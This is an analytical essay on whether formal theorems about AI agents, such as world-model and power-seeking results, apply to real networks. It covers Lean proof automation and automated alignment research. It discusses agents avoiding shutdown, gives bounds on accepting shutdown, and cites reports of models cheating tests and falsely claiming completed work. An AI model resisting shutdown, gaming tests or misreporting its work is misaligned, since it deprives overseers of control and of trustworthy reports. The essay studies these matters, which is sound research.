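Theorists can sometimes justify assuming that a network has a feature without looking inside it, by proving that any agent that passes a certain test must have that feature. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) does this for a *world model*, here meaning an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

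Their environment is an MDP without rewards. It has finitely many states, its rules never change, and the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, such as reaching the storeroom and then ringing a bell, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent must succeed at every such goal at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent would. Its choices then determine an estimate $\hat P$ of any transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

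$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof extracts the estimate from the agent's choices. Suppose a door opens 70 percent of the time when a robot pushes it. The robot can succeed either by pressing a left button and then having the door open at most $k$ times in ten pushes, or by pressing a right button and then having it open more than $k$ times. An ideal robot presses the right button when $k$ is 6, because the door has a 65 percent chance of opening more than six times. It presses the left button when $k$ is 7, because the door has a 62 percent chance of opening at most seven times. The switch from right to left at $k = 7$ shows that the door opens about 70 percent of the time.

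The method works even when the agent is far from optimal. A robot with $\delta=0.4$ might press the wrong button at $k=7$, but not at $k=6$ or $k=8$, where the difference between the options is too large. This is the same value-gap argument used for near-optimal policies. For a transition with probability one half, the error is at most 0.1 with a perfect agent at $n=51$. The same bound holds at $n=501$ for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one.

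Richens and colleagues thus replace an assumption about a network's internals with one about its performance, which doesn't depend on its architecture or training. But the theorem shows only that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model, and they acknowledge that it doesn't show the agent using that information to plan. An early title, *General agents need world models*, could suggest that it does. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) likewise separates the information a system has from the computation it performs. An enormous table listing the best action for every goal would contain a world model in the theorem's sense, even though it only looks up answers.

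The result is also less informative about rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the estimate from a perfect agent with $n=51$ could still be off by 0.006, six times the true value. An agent that pursues only goals for the very next step needs no world model, and Richens and colleagues prove that no transition probability can be worked out from its choices.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue against the assumption that one failure rate holds for every goal. They prove that if an agent is less than optimal and chooses each action from the current state and goal alone, then for any $\delta$ below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very long one, at which it does worse than $\delta$ allows. Long goals are a problem because small shortfalls compound. An agent that does 99 percent as well as the best possible agent on each sub-goal does only 37 percent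 as well on a sequence of 100. The proof doesn't cover agents that remember what they have already done, as language-model agents can. It is consistent with the original theorem, which fixes $n$ in advance, but it makes the theorem's premise look demanding when $n$ is large.

Their alternative certifies one transition at a time. If the agent performs well on goals that depend only on that transition, the error is at most

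$$\frac{1}{1-2\delta}\left(\frac{1}{2(n+1)}+\delta P(1-P)\right).$$

At $P=0.5$, $n=50$ and $\delta=0.05$, the new bound is about 0.025, while the original bound is 0.10. Lu and colleagues present the faster improvement with $n$ as an advance, although Richens and colleagues report a similar rate when $\delta$ is small. The new bound also gets worse quickly as $\delta$ approaches one half. A bigger problem is that the certification procedure takes the true transition probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it. So it can confirm that an agent understands a part of the world people have already measured, but they can't use it to learn about the rest.

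Richens and colleagues also ran an experiment in which their assumption failed. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. Yet the world models extracted from these agents were accurate on average, and their error fell as the agents could handle longer goals, at about the rate in the bound. The theorem was therefore useful for predicting how error scales even in agents that didn't meet its conditions, at least in a very small environment.

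### When different idealizations agree

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, the biologist Richard Levins (1966) proposed dealing with false assumptions by using several models that are wrong in different ways. If they all lead to the same conclusion, that conclusion probably doesn't depend on what any one of them gets wrong. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Philosophers call this method robustness analysis.

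A standard example concerns a pest and the predator that eats it. In the simplest model, due to Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, the numbers of prey $V$ and predators $P$ change at the rates

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=rV-aVP,\qquad \frac{dP}{dt}=bVP-mP.$$

Both populations are steady when $V=m/b$ and $P=r/a$. If all four constants are 1, each population is steady at 1, in suitable units. Spraying a pesticide that kills both species at a rate of 0.2 lowers prey growth $r$ to 0.8 and raises predator deaths $m$ to 1.2. The steady population of the pest, which is the prey, therefore rises to 1.2, and that of the predator falls to 0.8.

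This model lets prey multiply without limit when there are no predators, which real prey can't do. If a shortage of food stops the prey population at 5, spraying still raises the prey, which are the pest, from 1 to 1.2 and lowers the predators from 0.8 to 0.56. The assumption of unlimited food was therefore harmless. But both versions also assume that the predators eat nothing else, so a farmer can't use either version to predict what will happen if the predators have other food.

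Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober argued in 1993 that models may agree because of something they have in common rather than because of anything in the world. If three models each have a 20 percent chance of giving a misleading result, the chance that all three do is 0.8 percent when the risks are independent, but 20 percent when the whole risk comes from one shared assumption. Michael Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2006) gave a more modest account, in which agreement helps identify a common structure and supports the conditional claim that systems with this structure will tend to show the effect. Biologists still have to find out whether a real population has the structure.

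*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the world-model theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments that the agent can't fully see, which removes two unrealistic assumptions. It also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough for the theorem to hold. But Cifuentes, Lu and Richens all still assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. The proofs need this because the agent has to return to the same state for repeated trials. A permanent shutdown allows no return, so none of the three results covers an environment that contains one.

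Turner and Tadepalli's and Tarsney's versions of the power-seeking results show that the tendency to seek power doesn't depend on perfect optimization or discounted rewards. The more specific conclusion that agents tend to preserve themselves is less robust, since in Gallow's model an agent with random desires will usually play Russian roulette. Most of these models also assume that swapping the values of two outcomes gives another goal that counts equally, which is the assumption critics doubt most.

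### A prediction that worked

Deep learning theory has a longer record of applying idealized mathematics to real networks. Its best-known practical success comes from studying networks with infinitely wide layers. Before training, engineers must choose hyperparameters such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. The best learning rate usually changes with network size, and trying many values on a very large network is too expensive.

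The width of a layer matters because each unit adds up signals from the whole layer below. Suppose every incoming signal has size 1 and an update changes every weight by 0.01, with all the changes pushing the sum in the same direction. With 100 inputs, the sum changes by 1. With 10,000, it changes by 100, which would destabilize training. Dividing the learning rate by 100 brings the change back to 1. Infinite-width analysis extends this reasoning to every layer to find the scaling rules that keep each layer learning at a sensible rate however wide the network gets.

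In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) used rules derived for infinitely wide networks to predict that the best settings for a small network should also be the best for a large one. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took only 7 percent as much compute as training it. The prediction could easily have failed, since no real network is infinitely wide.

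Later tests have mostly supported the method but not the explanation. In *A Large-Scale Exploration of µ-Transfer* (2024), Lucas Lingle found that learning rates carried over well in most settings, in models of up to 10 billion parameters. In *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024), Everett, Xiao and colleagues trained tens of thousands of models and found that other scaling rules also work, including some that the assumptions of earlier theory would have excluded. In *Weight Decay May Matter More Than µP for Learning Rate Transfer in Practice* (2025), Kosson, Welborn and colleagues found that the theory's assumption about how updates reinforce one another held only briefly at the start of realistic training. For most of the run, weight decay, a routine step that repeatedly shrinks the weights, instead kept learning stable across widths.

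A successful prediction justifies relying on the method in similar cases, but it doesn't prove that the assumptions are true. Anyone using the same theory for a different purpose would have to check them again.

### Bounds that were true and empty

The main failure concerns the question of why trained networks do well on new data. The traditional answer was a *uniform convergence* bound, which guarantees with high probability that, for every function the network could learn,

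$$\text{error on new data}\;\le\;\text{error on training data}+\text{allowance}.$$

The allowance grows with the variety of functions the network can represent and shrinks with the amount of data.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, trained standard networks on images from ten categories with the labels assigned at random. The networks memorized all the labels but would be wrong on about 90 percent of new images, because random labels contain no pattern to learn. Traditional bounds on the error rate for new images add an allowance to the training error. This allowance doesn't depend on whether the labels make sense, so it must be at least 0.9 to cover the random case. For a network trained on correct labels that makes no training errors, such a bound therefore guarantees, at best, an error rate of no more than 90 percent.

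The natural reply was to count only the functions that training finds. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning*, constructed cases where even this doesn't help. In one, a network learns to tell points on a sphere in 1,000 dimensions from points on a slightly larger sphere around it, and it classifies new points well. Nagarajan and Kolter then move each training point straight across to the other sphere and change its label to match. The moved points look exactly like a fresh random sample, but the network gets nearly all of them wrong, because it has learned to give the old label close to each training point. A uniform bound has to cover samples like this, so the gap it allows between training error and real error is close to 1, although the network's real error is small.

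Theorists have since put more effort into bounds for the particular network that training produced. In one type, the allowance depends on how many bits $b$ it takes to describe the network. With $N$ independent training examples and 99 percent confidence, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2+\ln 100}{2N}}.$$

With a million examples, a network that compresses to 100,000 bits has an allowance of 0.19, while one that needs 16 million bits has an allowance of 2.4, which is too large to guarantee anything. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, used a bound of this family to get meaningful guarantees for language models, but these apply to heavily compressed models and cover only average performance on data like the training data. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2020), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested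 proposed explanations directly. They compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks and found that several with theoretical support predicted performance poorly.

Realistic assumptions are not enough to make a theorem useful. Uniform convergence bounds required little beyond independent samples, which was roughly true in these experiments. The bounds held for real networks, but they were not useful because they ruled out almost nothing. The infinite-width theory rested on partly false assumptions, yet it predicted which learning rate to use, and engineers could test that prediction.

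Successes like this one still cover only a small part of training. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a "significant gap" between typical training setups and theoretical models of them, and lists common techniques whose effects theorists can't explain. It also calls for guarantees about agents that could run on real hardware, rather than stand-ins such as Solomonoff induction.

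### Theorems that need less

Some theorems don't have to pass any of these tests because they aren't meant as predictions. One counterexample, however artificial, refutes a claim that something always happens. Nagarajan and Kolter's spheres don't resemble a deployed system, but they show that low error on new data doesn't guarantee an informative uniform bound. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors refute the claim that AIXI performs well on every universal machine, whether or not any real system has such a prior.

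Part of the 2021 power-seeking paper works in the same way. Its abstract mentions researchers who answer worries about AI by saying that reinforcement-learning agents need not have human-like instincts for power. The theorem shows that an agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown without any such instinct, and one small MDP is enough to establish that. The paper's definition of POWER also made it possible to distinguish acting optimally from seeking POWER, which people had confused, since the best action sometimes leads to less POWER than another.

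This defense does not extend to predictions. Refuting the claim that an agent without a survival instinct would never resist shutdown gives no support to the prediction that trained networks will probably resist shutdown.

### The four tests and the 2021 theorem

| Test | What the theorem would need | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| Look inside the network | a goal that ranks outcomes, and planning that serves it | Partly. Researchers have found plans in Sokoban networks and short-range plans in some language models, but no goal of this kind. |
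| Replace the assumption with testable behavior | tests of performance that imply near-optimal choices, and a way to tell which goals training makes likely | Partly. Value gaps can stand in for perfect optimization where someone can measure them. Nothing comparable exists for the likelihood of goals. |
| Change the idealization | the same tendency in models with different assumptions | Yes, more than any other test. The tendency survives many decision rules, but most versions still treat swapped goals alike. |
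| Derive a new prediction | a forecast of how many networks, trained on many different rewards, will avoid shutdown in a new situation | Not in the experiments described here. Most of them gave a model one goal in its instructions. |

Researchers have gone furthest with the test that needs only more mathematics. Testing the prediction in the last row could produce evidence against the assumption about swapped goals, and researchers could try this first on small networks.

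## What automated proof can and cannot supply

The mathematical part of a transfer argument is quickly becoming easier to produce. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an AI model it hadn't released, covering 372 groups of results. The Indian Express article *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

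OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Many of the rest came with proofs in Lean, a *proof assistant* (software that checks every step of a formal proof from its stated assumptions). Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* put the share at about a third in early November. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) put it at 42 percent of the main results at the end of the month. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but worries about the majority without a Lean proof.

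AI systems have also become much better at translating existing proofs into Lean. In May 2026, Meta claimed to have formalized 26 textbooks, but the result was full of errors. In September, Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts accepted the result. Quanta Magazine reports that by November the same task took 30 hours. Axiom Math, a startup, has since formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and says it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process. The power-seeking theorems have much shorter proofs, so alignment theorists can expect checked proofs of such results almost on demand.

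### A premise that nobody has checked

The following slightly simplified Lean code describes a network that can stay on for a reward of 100 or shut down for a reward of 20.

```
inductive Choice
  | stayOn
  | shutDown

def value : Choice → Nat
  | stayOn   => 100
  | shutDown => 20

def Optimal (c : Choice) := ∀ d, value d ≤ value c

theorem avoids_shutdown
    (network : Choice) (h : Optimal network) :
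    network = stayOn
```

The proof shows that if the network chose to shut down, `h` would imply that 100 is at most 20, which is false. But `h` is the premise that the network's choice is optimal, and anyone who applies the theorem to a particular network has to prove that premise. Lean accepts the theorem without that proof, and would accept the theorem even if every real network chose to shut down.

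A careless user can also add the premise by declaration:

```
axiom premise : Optimal our_network
```

Lean will now accept the conclusion that `our_network` stays on. It can list the axioms behind any result, so a careful reader will notice this axiom, but Lean cannot compare it with the network. If another line defines `our_network` as one that shuts down, the axiom contradicts the definition, and Lean will accept a proof of any statement.

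In a small enough environment, somebody could prove the premise that a trained network acts optimally. A network is a mathematical function, so an experimenter could run it on every state of the eight-state example from the 2021 power-seeking paper, record its choices, and have Lean check that they are optimal for a given reward function. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{5000}$ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, which is too many to check one by one. A proof would have to exploit some structure in the model's billions of parameters, and it would still only describe the model's behavior in a formal environment. Lean can compare that environment with another formal description, but not with the people, computers and off switches that the model will actually interact with.

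### Proving the wrong theorem

Mathematicians have a milder version of this problem, because a checked proof may not prove what they think it does. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1. The proof used the factorization $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is wrong, since at $x=0$ the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. They asked the chatbot to write the same argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, so Lean's approval was no evidence for the original argument.

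Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One estimate in the written proof needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. The researchers don't claim the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

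It is worse when the formal theorem doesn't match the problem. In October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a mathematical object. Five physicists agreed to vet the proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". They compared its definitions with the standard ones and found that OpenAI's formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They then wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed.

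Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they did this without claiming to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. But a blog post titled *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that OpenAI proved only a weak form of existence, which the official problem statement explicitly excludes. Running Lean again won't settle this dispute, because the dispute is about the statement that was proved, not the proof.

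The physicists could compare the theorem with textbook definitions and an official problem. No such document exists for a language model, so anyone who applies a power-seeking theorem to one has to compare the formal definitions with the network itself and with the situations in which people will use it.

### The power-seeking theorems with a cheap prover

Automation would still remove many of the difficulties people have had with these theorems. If the 2021 paper's definitions were in Lean, a prover could determine whether Pac-Man with a randomly moving ghost meets the conditions, which Turner and his critic disputed. Lean would also have rejected the step in Krakovna and Kramar's proof that needs the reverse of the assumption they state.

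A prover can also look for the weakest assumption that still gives the conclusion. Krakovna and Kramar's random draw from the goals that fit the training data is more than they need. Suppose each goal that favors shutdown has $n$ swapped partners that favor staying on, and no two goals share a partner. Suppose also that training makes a goal that favors shutdown at most $w$ times as likely as each of its partners. If $P_{\text{off}}$ is the total probability of goals that favor shutdown, adding up these inequalities gives

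$$n\,P_{\text{off}}\;\le\;w\,(1-P_{\text{off}}),\qquad\text{so}\qquad P_{\text{off}}\;\le\;\frac{w}{w+n}.$$

Setting $w$ to 1 gives the original result. With nine partners, the network's goal will probably favor staying on as long as $w$ is below 9. This limit can't be loosened, because the earlier example with nine alternatives to shutdown reaches the bound exactly.

This partly answers the claim that justifying assumptions will be as hard as ever when proofs are easy to produce. Showing that $w$ is below 9 should be much easier than showing that it is exactly 1.

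Adding error terms is just as routine. Suppose a network faces the choice and falls short of the best possible result for its goal by at most $\varepsilon$ on average. Let $m$ be the probability that training produces a goal for which staying on is no worse than shutdown, but better by less than $\Delta$, with all goals measured on the same scale. Combining this with the value-gap argument gives

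$$P(\text{accepts shutdown})\;\le\;\frac{w}{w+n}+m+\frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta}.$$

If $n=99$, $w=3$, $m=0.05$, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\Delta=20$, the bound is about 13 percent. If $w$ is 81 and everything else stays the same, it is 55 percent, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the network will probably avoid shutdown. Lean would check both calculations equally happily. To know which one to use, somebody has to find out several things about the network:

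| Symbol | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| $n$ | which outcomes the network's goal treats as different, and how many of them it could reach |
| $w$ | how much likelier training makes a goal that favors shutdown than its swapped partners |
| $m$ | how often training produces a goal that is nearly indifferent to shutdown |
| $\varepsilon$ | how far the network falls short of the best it could do for its own goal, which may not be the training reward |

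All four also presuppose that the network has a goal of the kind the theorem describes.

Machines can also find counterexamples. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The counterexamples in the power-seeking debate are much smaller. The trade-school story, for example, needs six states with at most two moves each. There are $6^{12}$, or about 2.2 billion, environments of that size in which every move succeeds, and a program could search them for cases where the action that leads to more POWER is usually not the best one. Such a search might have exposed, within a day, the early misinterpretation that Shah and Kosoy pointed out.

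Researchers could also use provers to work on Turner and Tadepalli's open conjecture about procedures that approach a power-seeking one, and to try to calculate how soon the tendency to seek power appears.

### A thousand variants

Cheap proofs could also make robustness analysis practical. Suppose a power-seeking theorem rests on ten assumptions, and each has one plausible alternative, giving 1,024 versions of the model. Few theorists would spend years on them, but machines could try them all. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding the solutions to ten open problems cost roughly $2,000 in tokens. At $200 each, 1,024 proofs would cost about $205,000. This figure is crude because people also helped prepare OpenAI's manuscripts, but most variants of a known proof should be easier than a famous open problem.

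The most useful result would be a list of the assumptions on which the conclusion depends. If agents avoid shutdown in every variant where swapped goals count equally, but in only half of the others, experimenters know to test first whether trained networks meet that condition. They can ignore assumptions that make no difference. Relying only on the number of variants where the conclusion holds would be a mistake, because all 1,024 may share a false assumption that was never varied.

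Now that proofs take much less work, there is also a new temptation to choose assumptions that give the desired theorem. A developer who wants a theorem in which its model accepts shutdown can get one by splitting shutdown into 81 states, as in Thorstad's Dreamland. A campaigner who wants the opposite result can merge the states again, and Lean will verify both proofs. Sutherland thinks OpenAI should publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve, because that is how open science works. Similarly, a proof about AI safety would be much more informative if it came with a list of every variant tried.

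### Is posing questions the new bottleneck?

*Theoretical Alignment’s Second Chance*, a forum essay written soon after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, predicted much of this. Its author expected near-superhuman provers within months and thought the bottleneck would then shift from solving problems to posing questions. The essay urged alignment theorists to agree on formal definitions, prepare lists of 100 to 1,000 questions, and demand formal proofs, because models tend to hide the flaws in arguments they can't complete.

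The author gave theorists two or three months to get ready, but the big improvement in formalization came about a year and a half later. The advice to get ready was still good. When the author tried to follow it, many of the necessary objects had no definition in Lean, including Nash equilibria and much of computational complexity.

Some of the missing pieces now exist. In *Updates*, the blogger gasstationmanager (2026) describes a library of Lean proofs about machine learning that includes the convergence of stochastic gradient descent. This doesn't supply the premise `h`, because standard convergence theorems assume an endless run with step sizes that shrink in a particular way. For functions as irregular as a network's loss, they also usually establish only that the slope approaches zero, which can happen while the network does much worse than the best possible policy.

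Posing questions may also become automated. Some of the questions that OpenAI's model answered in October were so specialized, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians doubted anyone at the company had thought of them. Infobae reports that they suspect the model posed the questions itself, and OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked. But an excellent mathematical question can still be useless for predicting what a network will do. The question has to be about a formal agent that resembles the network, and nobody can judge that resemblance from the mathematics alone.

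### Automating the experiments as well

Justifying a modelling assumption is mostly empirical work, and AI systems are starting to automate that too. If agents can both run the experiments and find the proofs, perhaps no part of a transfer argument will remain hard to produce.

In small environments this is quite plausible. Suppose an agent trains 1,000 networks in mazes where shutdown never comes up, then tests each one in a new maze that offers shutdown and nine alternatives. If half of the networks accept shutdown, and the bound above holds with equality, $w$ is about 9. The theorem then makes a falsifiable prediction that, if $w$ stays the same, the share accepting shutdown should fall to 9/108, or about 8 percent, in mazes with 99 alternatives. An agent that can write and run code could do the whole experiment with little help, and the experiment would test the theorem better than most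 of the work published so far.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why this won't be enough. They separate "crisp" tasks, where experts can reliably agree on the right answer, from "fuzzy" ones, where they can't. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are crisp tasks, but deciding what the results imply is fuzzy. In the maze experiment, the counting is crisp, but it is a fuzzy question whether $w$ in a maze is any guide to $w$ in a language model that runs a company's servers.

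In their view, the problem is that researchers can't measure what they most want to know. Nobody can safely give an advanced system a real chance to do serious harm and see whether it takes it, so researchers have to study substitutes and judge how relevant these are. In some experiments, for example, a strong model learns from a weaker model's flawed labels. Suppose the weak model scores 60, and the strong one scores 75 but would have scored 80 with correct labels. The strong model has then closed 75 percent of the gap. Agents already work on improving scores like this one, using measures that people chose. Raising the score is a well-defined task, but somebody still has to judge whether a higher score shows that people could supervise a system more capable than they are.

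Bowkis and colleagues think that automated research will contain mistakes that are harder to catch than human ones. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents built from the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes, and their papers may share assumptions, so agreement among ten papers is weaker evidence than it looks. Current models add to the concern, since on impossible coding tasks Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples.

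These are good reasons to distrust a safety assessment written by agents. But the claim that machine errors are harder to spot rests mostly on argument rather than experiment, and Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments to measure how well agents handle fuzzy tasks. One is to give agents the records of a research project that finished after their training data ends, and see whether they reach the right conclusions. If agents did better than human researchers on many such projects, there would be little reason to think that only people can judge whether a model fits a network.

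*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, gives a different reason for doubt. It argues that progress in alignment research depends on building institutional capacity. Some forecasters expect most of this research to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months, when AI systems are capable enough to do it, but the paper argues that they overlook structural barriers. Such barriers also affect research on power-seeking. To measure how much weight training gives to different goals in a frontier model, researchers would have to train many copies of it with different rewards, which only a few companies can afford. They would also need the details of its training. OpenAI removed some of these details from METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, and a smarter research agent wouldn't have made them public.

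### Principle and practice

However much provers improve, a proof can't establish that its own premises are true of a network. Theorists can derive a premise from another theorem, as Richens and colleagues did for world models, but that theorem has premises too, and someone still has to test them.

Justified assumptions are scarce at present for more ordinary reasons. Experiments cost money, companies keep training details secret, and until recently few theorists had much reason to state exactly which quantity an experimenter should measure. AI systems can help reduce the cost of experiments and specify what to measure, and regulators or the companies themselves could address the secrecy. Proof automation can't justify modelling assumptions, but that doesn't mean justified assumptions will stay scarce.

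Empirical evidence will probably stay scarce longest for the situations that matter most, such as a capable network's first real chance to escape oversight. Neither human nor automated researchers can stage that event many times and count the results. The best substitute is a long record of correct predictions about cases that people can check, made before anyone knew the results. AI systems could help build that record much faster, as long as someone also counts the failed predictions.
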